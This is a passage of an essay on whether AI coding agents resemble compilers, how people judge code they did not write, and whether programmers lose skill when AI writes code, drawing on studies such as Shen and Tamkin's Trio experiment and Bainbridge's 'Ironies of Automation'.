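All these safeguards protect what the language defines, but programs depend on more than that. The software developer Joel Spolsky gave the problem its usual name in 2002, when he proposed that every non-trivial abstraction is "leaky" to some degree. Sooner or later, its users run into the details it was supposed to hide. One of his examples was a large table of numbers that a program can go through row by row or column by column. Both orders give the same answer, but one can be much slower because of how the computer arranges memory. The statistician's parcel count stopped at 16,777,216 because of another leaked detail, the number format used to calculate her average.

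The plans for FORTRAN that Backus and his colleagues published in 1954, before it was finished, included advice on helping the compiler. If the product a × b appeared in several places, the programmer was to write a × b × c as (a × b) × c, so that the compiler would recognise the repetition and calculate a × b only once. To follow this advice, a scientist had to know a little about how the compiler worked.

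Some leaks affect security. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of cryptographic code, which has to take the same time for every input so that an attacker can't learn about a secret by measuring how long each attempt takes. Most languages give programmers no way to state this requirement, so a compiler can follow the language's rules and still produce code that runs faster for some inputs than for others. Specialists used to write such passages in assembly language. Trail of Bits has since extended LLVM so that the compiler can keep the timing constant. A programmer who didn't know about the danger would never have asked for either remedy. Even after decades of reliable compilers, somebody still has to understand the layer below and tell other programmers when it matters.

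Deliberate sabotage can defeat even an expert who reads all the source. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how he had altered a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the source. The source of both the compiler and the login program was then clean, but a login program built with the altered compiler still accepted the secret password.

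Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code could protect people from untrusted software, and that it might be more important to trust the people who wrote it. The computer scientist David Wheeler later worked out a way to test a compiler for tampering. Someone builds the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to build the same source again. The final program should match, bit for bit, the one that the suspect compiler produces from its own source. A mismatch suggests tampering. Nobody has to read machine code, but the test works only because compilers produce the same output from the same input, and because there is a second compiler that the attacker hasn't altered.

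### A hundred readers and one

Most users of a compiler or library trust it partly because they assume other people have read its code. Suppose 100 people read it, and each independently has a 5% chance of spotting a certain fault. The chance that they all miss it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so at least one of them finds it about 99.4% of the time.

A shared library may well have 100 readers. Code that an agent writes for one project usually has one or two, or none if the developer only runs the program to see whether it works. The analyst's own ability stays the same, but if an agent writes her a private grouping function to replace the library's, it might never be read by anyone with the right training.

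The 99.4% figure depends heavily on the assumption that readers find faults independently, which fails if some faults are hard for everyone to find. Throughout the table, a single reader finds 5% of faults on average, but the difficulty of the faults varies.

| How hard the faults are to spot | 1 reader | 10 readers | 100 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reader has a 5% chance with every fault | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
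| 9% chance with half the faults, 1% with the rest | 5% | 35% | 82% |
| 50% chance with a tenth of the faults, none with the rest | 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, 90% of the faults are ones that no reader in the group could spot. The word `float` might be such a fault if all the readers were statisticians who had never used C. Going from ten readers to 100 makes practically no difference, and adding one low-level programmer would help more than adding 90 statisticians.

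The evidence on how much people's mistakes overlap is indirect, because it concerns writing programs more than reading them. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Yang and colleagues relied on a majority vote among compilers, which fails if most of them make the same mistake, but they never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suggest this is because most of the faults arise while a compiler works on its own internal version of the program, and these versions differ greatly between compilers. If they are right, a group of readers with varied training should be more useful than a larger group with the same training.

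Large numbers of users and readers can also miss a lot. GCC and LLVM had many of each when the Utah group found 281 faults in them, and GCC's developers rated 25 of the GCC faults serious enough to block a release. The true figure for shared code is therefore probably well below 99.4%, and many libraries have far more users than readers. But shared code has an advantage whatever the exact percentage, because one person's discovery of a fault can lead to a repair for everybody. If an agent makes the same mistake in private functions for a thousand companies, each company has to discover it separately.

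Trail of Bits recommends having agents assemble programs from parts that somebody has already checked, such as a standard login module, instead of writing everything afresh. An agent that uses NumPy's averaging function is using code that other people have read, though the project also inherits any faults they missed. But agents don't reliably reuse code unprompted. Ma and colleagues found that their agents rewrote functions that already existed in the same project.

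### Is AI the next compiler?

In *LLMs are compilers*, Haldar argues that a language model translates English into a programming language much as a compiler translates C into machine code. Programmers no longer debug the assembly code their compilers produce, and Haldar expects that models will eventually be as reliable as compilers. In *Large Language Models*, Marcondes, Almeida and Novais (2023) explored a similar idea, in which models are the compilers for a new generation of programming languages.

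A common reply is that compilers are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, while a model may write a different program each time. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, answers that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Many processes in computers are already unpredictable. A garbage collector, which frees memory a program has finished with, runs at times the programmer can't foresee, and tasks that run side by side may finish in any order. Haldar thinks developers can manage a model's variability in the same way, with clear specifications, tests and human feedback.

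This is a good answer to anyone who thinks variation alone disqualifies a model. But a garbage collector varies only in when it runs, which should not affect the analyst's sales total. Variation in a model's output may change what the total includes.

Haldar's wider argument depends on having a reliable check. Computers can copy a file over a faulty network because the receiving machine calculates a checksum, a short value derived from the copy, and compares it with the sender's. If the two differ, it requests the file again. This works well because everyone agrees on what a correct copy is. For generated code, someone has to define correct behaviour first, and the check has to detect when the code departs from it. The statistician's routine passed her test on a million records.

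Researchers who use models inside compilers have reached much the same view. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The New Compiler Stack*, reviewed 159 studies and concluded that whenever a model changes code directly, developers need to validate the result in a separate step. They also describe a safer approach in which the model only chooses from a list of changes the compiler can already make. A poor choice might make the program slow, but the compiler still does the translating.

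The main objection from Trail of Bits is that models, unlike compilers, may not preserve a program's meaning. The author had written Vendetect, a tool that looks for copied code, and another developer asked Claude to fix a crash in it. Claude blamed a function that called itself repeatedly, which can exhaust memory in Python, and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced results. The original function had been safe because it never called itself more than a few times. The crash actually came from two files whose names differed only in capital letters, which the developer's Mac treated as the same name. Failing tests exposed the mistake, and the author's familiarity with the function helped explain it. The incident shows that a change can remove the symptom a user complained about and still stop the program from doing its job, but one case from 2025 can't show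 how often current models do this.

Eline objects on different grounds. When someone reports a fault in an ordinary compiler, developers can find the responsible lines, correct them and add a test that will catch the fault if it returns. Nobody can yet do this with a model, because researchers can't reliably find which of its internal numbers caused a mistake and adjust only those. This is a strong objection to keeping only the English request and regenerating the program whenever something changes, since an old fault might come back each time. The objection is weaker if the team keeps the generated code, because they can then find a fault in it, repair it and write a test, as they would with a colleague's work.

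### The same answer every time

A translator can be repeatable without preserving meaning, or preserve meaning without being repeatable, though people on both sides of this dispute often treat the two as one property. Suppose the analyst asks for "last year's sales by region", and her company's financial year runs from April to March. A perfectly repeatable model might write a program for January to December every time, and she could repeat the request a hundred times without seeing any sign of the mistake. Another model might write a different program each time but always use the right twelve months. She would have more reason to complain about the first model, even though its repeatability makes it more like a compiler.

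In a small Trail of Bits experiment, the author asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to a whole number. They all gave the same translation, which the author considers subtly wrong. Whole numbers of this type have a maximum in C, and the language doesn't define what happens when a program exceeds it, whereas in Python the number keeps growing.

The example is weaker evidence that models mistranslate than it looks. The Python function gives the right answer wherever C defines one, and C allows any result beyond the maximum, so a C compiler could validly treat the function the same way. The translation is wrong only if the original programmer was relying on what one particular compiler did past that limit. As the author says, nobody can learn that from the C code. Three models given only that code can therefore agree on a translation that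 differs from what the programmer intended.

Keles makes a broader argument from the same difficulty, which would apply even to a model that never made an ordinary mistake. A request for a note-taking app fits a huge number of possible programs. The model has to decide how to store the notes, what to do when saving fails, how to protect private text and what to sacrifice for speed. Compilers also make decisions for the programmer, such as where to put data in memory, but the programming language's definition limits them, and English has no such definition. A model could make only sensible choices and still produce the wrong program, and the user might not find out what those choices were until much later.

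People gave vague instructions to other people long before AI, as Keles acknowledges. A human programmer who received the analyst's request would also have to decide which year she meant. A coding agent is more like a contractor than a compiler here, because it can ask what she meant, as a good contractor would. One question about the financial year would have prevented her mistake. But she can't settle every choice this way, because she might not know how to answer questions about number formats or memory.

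Repeatability still has practical uses, even though it can't guarantee the right meaning. Loukides points out that to reproduce a failure and reason about its cause, programmers need a fixed statement of what the software does. An English request isn't such a statement, even with the model's random variation turned off, because a small change in wording or an update to the model can still produce a completely different program. Some developers have proposed writing the statement in small, precise languages designed for particular kinds of work, as in *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026). For most projects, Loukides recommends keeping the generated code and treating it as the definitive account of what the program does. The compiler then reliably translates that code, including any mistakes, and somebody still has to check whether it does what the user wanted.

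## Must one be able to write code in order to judge it?

The statistician had never written C, but she could have caught the fault in her averaging routine if she had known two facts: `float` in C means a 32-bit number, and a 32-bit floating-point count stops at 16,777,216. A colleague could have told her both in a minute, and she still wouldn't have been able to write the routine herself.

The first premise of the worry is that judging code takes competence in that kind of code. Many programmers take this competence to mean being able to write it. If they are right, nobody can judge a layer they have never worked in. But if it's enough to know how such code goes wrong, people could also learn to judge it by reading code, repairing it or asking someone. The statistician, though, didn't know which two facts to ask for, and her next routine might depend on two others.

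### What a program's text leaves out

The Danish computer scientist Naur gave the classic argument for learning by writing in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He thought the main result of programming was the understanding programmers build as they work, which he called a theory of the program. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is the way it is, and see where a new requirement fits. Naur didn't think anyone could write all of this down. To fit in a new requirement, a programmer has to notice how it resembles something the program already does. Naur compared this to recognising a face or a tune, which people can't reduce to rules.

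In one of his examples, a group of compiler writers, group B, wanted to extend a compiler that another group, group A, had built. Group B had the annotated source, the design documents and group A's personal advice. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documents. Group A spotted the problem instantly each time and suggested a simple solution within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

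Group B's patches had the same kind of fault as the twelve rounding functions, which gave correct answers but duplicated each other. Naur argued that simplicity and good structure mean something only to people who have the theory of the program, because judging these qualities requires comparing the program with others that could have done the same job.

His example supports a narrower conclusion than the first premise, though. Group B could write compilers, since it finished one, but it didn't know this particular compiler well. Group A was judging proposals that other people had written. So a reviewer needs to know the program being changed, but doesn't need to have written the change.

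Naur thought that people acquire a theory of a program mostly by doing. A newcomer has to work closely with programmers who already have it, much as a music student has to play under a teacher's guidance. He called rebuilding a theory from documents alone "strictly impossible", but in the same passage he described it as costly and likely to produce a somewhat different theory, a weaker claim that is easier to believe. His evidence was two cases from his own and his colleagues' experience. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, applies Naur's idea to whole teams and calls their loss of shared understanding cognitive debt.

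### Do people who can't do a task fail to see it done badly?

A second argument is about competence in general. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, proposed that unskilled people carry a "dual burden" because they make mistakes and also lack the skill to notice them. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it in her own sentences and miss the same error in other people's. In four studies, people with low scores overestimated how well they had done.

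Statisticians have objected that luck could produce much of this pattern. Suppose 100 programmers of equal ability take a test, and each correctly expects to score about 60%. Luck spreads their results, so that the lowest quarter averages 50% and the highest quarter 70%. The lowest quarter looks overconfident by ten points and the highest looks underconfident by ten, although all 100 judged their ability equally well.

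*Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) describes an experiment that removed part of this problem by measuring people's skill in one set of trials and their errors in judging themselves in another. The pattern still appeared, but people's scores accounted for nearly all of it, and differences in self-insight for almost none. Defenders of the effect reply that two of the original four studies and some later research are hard to explain by luck, as summarised in *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*.

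This dispute is mostly about how people judge themselves, while a code reviewer judges someone else's work. Kruger and Dunning tested that too in their third study, where students who were weak in grammar graded other students' grammar tests less accurately than strong students did. Luck is a poor explanation for this difference, because it would put some students in the wrong group and so make the difference smaller.

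The grading result is reasonable support for the first premise, because the same knowledge seems to help people both do a task and judge it. But the result doesn't show that people have to do the task to get that knowledge. A student who learned the rules from a textbook might grade well without having written much.

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, adds a reason why writing code might still matter. He cites the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism, such as a sewing machine or a can opener, far better than they do. Programmers who misunderstand a complicated program usually find out when they try to change it by hand and the change doesn't work. But when an agent makes the change and it passes the tests, a reviewer who misunderstands the program gets no such warning.

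On this view, writing code both builds a person's understanding and tests it. Reviewers could test their understanding in other ways, for instance by predicting what the code will do with an odd input and then running it, but nothing forces them to.

### Experts who don't practise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have made the best-known case that people can become experts without practising. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work as its practitioners do. Collins had spent about thirty years talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, but he couldn't do their research. In a test in the 2000s, he and one of them separately answered seven questions about the field, and nine other researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which came from the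 physicist, and the other two picked Collins.

Collins and Evans think project managers and reviewers of grant applications often rely on this kind of expertise. A software manager might have it too, and could explain why cryptographic code must take the same time for every input and ask good questions about a design. But the physicists tested only whether Collins could talk about their work, and never asked him to find a mistake in a calculation. The manager might discuss constant-time code fluently and still overlook a line whose running time depends on the input. Collins also needed decades of conversation with working physicists, and the statistician has no low-level programmers to talk to.

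Code auditors are a closer comparison, because they do find mistakes. Security companies such as Trail of Bits look for flaws in customers' programs, which they usually haven't seen before. For the most critical flight software, the DO-178C standard requires someone other than the author to do much of the checking. A new reader can have an advantage, because the author may see what he meant to write instead of what he wrote. An outsider found the flaw in Sakana AI's scoring, and the Utah researchers found hundreds of faults in compilers that other people had built.

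So people can judge code they didn't write. However, nearly all auditors are programmers, and many write small attack programs to confirm the flaws they suspect. Their success doesn't show how well someone who had never written that kind of code would do.

### A search for planted faults

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) reports an experiment that measured how much it helps to have written the code oneself. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers, all of whom knew at least basic Java. The three small tasks were removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant solved one task by hand and another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition,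 and the code had to pass their tests.

The researchers first told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that they wouldn't study their code unusually closely. The researchers then planted faults in the code, such as changing a number by one, reversing a condition, or swapping a plus for a minus. Participants had to find the faults by reading, without outside help. In the third task, they searched a ready-made solution they had never seen.

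| | Written by hand | Generated with AI | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 124 of 140 | 112 of 140 | 117 of 175 |
| Share found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Modelled time per fault | 33 seconds | 42 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Finds that people put down to memory | 59% | 34% | – |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between tasks, and for the order of the tasks. The plain averages are higher, at 37, 60 and 109 seconds, because a few people were very slow.

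Both differences in time are statistically significant, but the one between generated and unseen code is far larger and much better established. People needed about 22% less time per fault in their own code than in generated code, but the data are consistent with anything from 1% to 38%. The shares of faults found are a less reliable comparison, because the unseen code had five faults and the other versions had four. Participants found slightly more faults in the unseen code than in the generated code. If some of them stopped looking after four, the 66.9% for unseen code understates what they could do.

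The same 35 people took part in all three conditions, so their programming skill was the same in each, but their familiarity with the code differed. The experiment therefore mainly measures familiarity, and it can't show that using AI makes anyone a worse judge of code in general. Showing that would take a study of what people can do with other code after using AI, such as Shen and Tamkin's trial with an unfamiliar Python library.

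Memory also helped in a way it wouldn't in ordinary work. The participants' code was correct until the researchers altered it, so anyone who remembered the original could notice the change. A fault in newly generated code is there from the start, so remembering the code doesn't reveal it. If the memory percentages apply to the totals in the table, participants found about 50 faults in their own code by means other than memory, and about 74 in the generated code. They might have found many of the remembered faults by reasoning as well, so these figures don't show that they reasoned better about generated code. But the figures do suggest that memory accounts for much of the advantage of having written the code.

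Writing code may also have taught them what to look for in similar code by other people, though the experiment didn't test this. In interviews, five participants thought that the mistakes they made while programming had shown them where to look. One said they had "already made the mistakes, and then you knew what to look out for".

Of the 33 participants who gave usable ratings, 18 rated their understanding of the two programs equally, 12 rated their understanding of their own code higher, and 3 rated their understanding of the generated code higher. The ratings were informative, as each extra point on the five-point scale went with about 20% less time per fault. Some general impressions were less reliable. One participant said human-written code was easier to follow and gave the unseen program as an example, but an AI had written that program too.

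People took about 25 minutes to write the code by hand and 15 with AI, but writing by hand saved them only half a minute when they later looked for faults. Each task involved a single method, which is a short named block of code. Several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with larger programs, which seems likely but is a guess.

The AI was also weak by late-2026 standards. It was a compressed version of Qwen3-32B that ran on the researchers' own computers with its reasoning mode switched off. In trials, it failed the grading task on all ten first attempts. Participants often had to step in, so they got to know the code. With a stronger model or an agent, they might have learned less about it, although better code might also be easier to follow.

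Each extra year of professional programming went with about 5% more time per fault, while each extra point of self-rated programming ability went with 37% less. In this model, one point of ability offsets about nine years of experience. The result for experience doesn't mean that work makes people worse at reading code, because the model compares people who gave themselves the same rating. Among those, someone who reached that level in two years may simply learn faster than someone who took ten. The researchers also recruited whoever was available, so a few unusual professionals among the students could have skewed the result. The link with ability is the more useful finding. It is larger than the 22% gap between people's own code and generated code, which suggests that programming ability mattered more for this task than having written the code.

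### Recognising code and understanding it

Three other studies tested understanding with questions instead of planted faults. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game based on noughts and crosses, with a five-by-five board. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their own programs.

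The size of the difference depended on the type of question. When students had to pick which of two equivalent snippets came from their program, the chatbot group was right 96% of the time and the agent group 59%, not much better than guessing. But because the snippets did the same thing, a reviewer could judge the program without remembering which one it used. The agent group also did worse when asked what a snippet was for, scoring 63% against 86%, and poor memory is a less convincing explanation for that gap. When students had to predict what would happen if the code changed, which is closest to what a reviewer does, the groups scored 74% and 75%. The researchers suspect that these questions may have been too easy.

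Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time scored higher than those who accepted them automatically, but still below the chatbot group's average. This might mean that reading code doesn't fully replace writing it. But only seven students accepted changes file by file, and they also had the best scores on an earlier web programming test. In both groups, students who did better on that test understood their programs better. When everyone then had to extend their programs without the agent, the two groups did about equally well. The agent users seem to have started with more complete code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

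Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found that using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had no clear effect on understanding. Fifteen graduate students added one feature to an unfamiliar web application without AI, then another with Copilot. They passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. Their scores on questions about the application were 52% without it and 48% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. All the students used Copilot second, when knowing the application a little might have raised their scores and tiredness might have lowered them. With only 15 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

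The two results conflict less than they appear to. Balepur and colleagues asked students about code that one group had largely written and the other had not. Qiao and colleagues asked mostly about existing code that no participant had written. Writing a feature by hand may teach people a lot about that feature but little about the rest of the program. If so, programmers who want to understand a large system would have to read its code whether or not they use AI.

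Qiao and colleagues also recorded what the students did while they had Copilot. Those who understood the application better went back about 11 times to look at code they had written or inserted, while the others did so about twice. Looking back may have helped them understand the application, but they may also have known what to look at because they already understood more.

### Students who understood more than they could write

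*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the ability to judge code from the ability to write it. The study gave 21 students an online shop with more than 200 files and asked them to add user registration. Eleven could use ChatGPT and ten could not. Everyone then had to add a login without outside help. After each task, the students sketched how the system's parts fitted together and answered questions about its details. Average understanding was again nearly the same, at 0.59 out of 1 with AI and 0.62 without.

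The researchers then sorted the students into three types by how much they relied on AI. Eight "AI-steered" students let it direct their work and scored only 0.36. This is weak evidence that relying on AI harms understanding, because the researchers chose the groups partly from the students' sketches and answers. Some of the eight had also worked without AI in the study, so the researchers put them in this group because of how they struggled or what they said about their habits.

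Ten other students understood the system about as well as the three most self-sufficient students, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.73. Yet only three of the ten finished the registration task, and none finished the login. However the researchers formed the groups, these students show that people can understand a program well and still be unable to write the next piece of it.

But while they could draw the system's parts and say how they were connected, they got stuck on details such as responses that arrive late and the quirks of the code that accesses the database. Serious faults are often hidden in such details. A student could have drawn a perfect diagram of the statistician's program, showing a file of records, a routine that averages them and a result, without learning anything about the number format that made the result wrong.

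### The specialist and the layer below

None of these four experiments gave specialists code from a layer they had never worked in. Oertel and colleagues' participants all knew Java, and the other participants were computer science students working on web applications. We therefore have to partly infer how far the first premise applies to the statistician.

She can judge parts of the routine better than a C programmer could. If it left out parcels with no delivery date, she would notice sooner than he would that the average was biased. She could also learn to check for particular dangers without writing any C. For a routine that only adds up records, she might need to check only a few things: how large the total can get, what type of number holds it, what happens to missing values, and whether the program reads past the end of the data. With that list and a few worked examples, she would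 have a fair chance of catching the fault she missed.

A list of dangers for the data library under the analyst's sales report, however, would be very long, because the library reserves and releases memory in many places. The reader would also have to trace how the dangers combine, since a mistake in one function may do harm only when another function runs later. By the time the analyst could do this reliably, she would have become competent in low-level code, even if she had never written any.

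The first premise therefore holds quite firmly for large or intricate code in an unfamiliar layer, but much less firmly for a short routine whose dangers someone has explained. There is little direct evidence for the stronger claim that a judge must be able to write the code. But someone has to know which dangers to put on the statistician's list, and so far the people who know have mostly learned by writing and repairing that kind of code.

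## Do programmers lose skill when AI writes the code?

If people learn how code goes wrong by writing and repairing it, AI is taking over the work that taught them. The same problem arose in industrial plants when computers began running them and operators had to watch the computer and take over when something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) asked how this would affect the operators.

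An operator who controls a plant by hand every day can bring it to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a few years may be inexperienced again. He will also have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge thought knowledge fades in the same way, because people recall best what they use often. She didn't expect classroom teaching to replace practice, because people also gain knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens. She reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who used to run them by hand, and that later operators couldn't be expected to have those skills.

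When a task is automated, the people who used to do it by hand lose their skill, and their successors never acquire it. In programming, researchers have tested in experiments whether people learn less when AI helps them, but much of the evidence that experts lose skill comes from their own reports.

Programmers have some advantages over Bainbridge's operators. A reviewer can usually take an hour to look something up or run the code again, whereas the operators of a failing plant may have only minutes. Coding agents still need frequent help, which gives people some practice. But Bainbridge argued that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. If she was right, programmers will get less practice as agents improve.

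### Learning a library with and without AI

The most direct test of whether AI stops programmers from learning is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Its 52 participants used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something such as a file. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a routine that fetched records and handled missing ones.

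Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. The assistant used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Everyone could search the web and read short instructions on Trio. They then took a quiz, without AI, that tested seven concepts through questions on debugging, reading code and general understanding. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had asked them to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

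The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, but a chart in the same summary shows about 65% for the group without AI. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%, although both documents report it as 17%. The small size of the groups creates more uncertainty than this discrepancy. The paper's statistics imply that the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. A randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen person from the AI group about 70% of the time.

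Participants with AI were about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading ones. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI.

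One of these errors comes from leaving out the word `await` in Python. Calling an asynchronous function doesn't run it. The call only produces a coroutine, a piece of work that is ready to start, and the program runs it when it reaches `await`. A programmer who leaves out `await` gets a warning that the coroutine was never awaited, and in finding out what that means, she learns an idea that the quiz tested. If an assistant writes `await` in the right place, she never sees the warning. This is a plausible explanation for the debugging gap, but the researchers hadn't planned to compare types of question and didn't test whether errors caused the learning.

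Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for less than four years. Those without AI did better at every level of experience. So experts can also fail to learn something new when using AI. There were too few of the least experienced participants to tell how much worse the problem is for newcomers.

### Six ways of using an assistant

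Shen and Tamkin watched the participants' screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant, which covered 24 of the 26 people who had it.

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
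| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three about 69%, which is roughly what people scored without AI. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, but those who had it chose how to use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the experiment therefore shows that AI caused the average difference between the groups, but the contrast between the six patterns is only descriptive. So the scores don't establish that AI does no harm when people ask it to explain things. People who ask for explanations may be more curious or already know more, and they might have scored well anyway.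 Comparing the bottom three rows with everyone who worked without AI is also not quite fair, because the group without AI had a stronger half too, whose average must have been above 67%.

The groups are also very small. The 86% is an average of only two scores, so one unusually low score could have changed it a lot. The 24% comes from four people who kept asking the assistant to find their mistakes. They may have learned little because they handed over the debugging, or they may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling.

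The second premise of the worry is that people gain competence by writing code. Participants who pasted the assistant's code into their files scored about the same on the quiz as those who typed it out, so typing code that someone else has worked out seems to teach very little. If writing code builds skill, it probably does so because the writer has to decide what to write and find out why it fails. A person might do some of that thinking about code that AI wrote, as the two highest scorers seem to have done, so the second premise may be too strict in requiring people to write the code themselves.

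### What the quiz leaves open

The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it can't show how long the gap would last. In a month, people in both groups might have forgotten most of what they learned. People who kept using Trio with AI might also catch up, because they would eventually run into the missing `await`, unless the assistant never made that mistake. The participants earned a flat fee and had no reason to remember Trio the next day. Some in the AI group said afterwards that they had felt lazy and wished they had paid more attention, which suggests they might have learned more if their jobs had depended on it.

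Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to leave people with even less understanding than chatbots do, because agents require less thought. Balepur and colleagues' experiment with a web game gives this some support, since students with an agent understood parts of their programs less well than those with a limited chatbot. But neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens over a career. A newcomer who directs agents for three years will work with many more systems than one who writes everything by hand, and might learn things from that variety that they couldn't learn from a single library.

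Researchers have found a similar loss of learning outside programming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with a GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. They had learned less, despite their better practice scores. A manager who judges a newcomer by the features he delivers with an agent could likewise overestimate how much he has learned.

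Neither trial provides much evidence about deskilling. The participants in Shen and Tamkin's study didn't know Trio beforehand, so they had no skill with it to lose. To measure deskilling, researchers would have to test experienced programmers without AI, let them work with agents for a year or more, then test them again, along with similar programmers who had kept writing code by hand.

### What experienced engineers report

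In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, then interviewed 53 of them about how AI was changing their work. Several thought they were losing skill or learning less. One used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details instantly when talking to colleagues, but now had to ask AI. Another said that people who track down a difficult fault by hand also learn how the system works, because they read documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant to the fault. Claude can take them straight to the problem, so they never read the rest.

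Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it too much. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to programmers. One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to write code alone. A senior engineer felt fairly secure because he mostly used AI where he already knew what the answer should look like. He had learned that by programming "the hard way", and thought that if he were using AI early in his career, he would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving.

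Others rejected the worry. One said that AI still made him think problems through and had sped up his learning in some areas, because he could try ideas faster. Another reported losing only less important skills, such as making charts, and still being able to write critical code very well. Both could be right, since a person can lose one skill while practising another.

A third engineer agreed that his skills were fading but thought he could regain them if he ever needed them. Whether he could depends on how quickly people relearn and whether he would notice that he needed to. For example, a reviewer who has forgotten how a running total can stop growing may see nothing in the code to remind him.

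One engineer objected that worrying about "getting rusty" assumes programming will one day go back to the way it was before AI, which he didn't expect. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to preserve the ability to write code for its own sake. But even if nobody writes code by hand again, the paradox of supervision applies as long as people have to judge what agents write. To answer it, the engineer would have to show either that judging code takes different skills from writing it or that people will no longer need to judge it.

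AI also let many of the staff work outside their specialities. A backend engineer, who normally works on the parts of a program that users don't see, used Claude to build a complicated user interface that impressed the designers. He admitted that he couldn't have made it himself. He can now produce more with Claude, but this doesn't show that he can judge interfaces any better than before. Specialists may notice more in their own field. For example, a security engineer recognised that one of Claude's proposals was clever "in the dangerous way".

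The interviews may be biased because Anthropic sells the tool, the staff weren't anonymous, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to take part. Employees of an AI company might play down a loss of skill, although a surprising number admitted to one. The models they used are also much less capable than those of late 2026, so engineers who hand over more work now may feel differently.

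### What surveys can and cannot measure

More than 30,000 people answered the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions. Among those who develop with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they already know and 61% use it to debug, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). If AI causes deskilling, these are the uses to worry about, because they replace practice in skills people already have. But 52% said they were still learning new coding skills.

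IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding* reports that 59% of respondents intentionally avoid using AI at work or school, presumably only for some tasks, since most of them also use it for at least an hour a day. It says that 17% gave the loss of job skills as a reason, but TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* describes what seems to be the same 17% as people who fear that AI will replace them. These are different fears, so the figure isn't firm evidence of how many programmers worry about losing skill.

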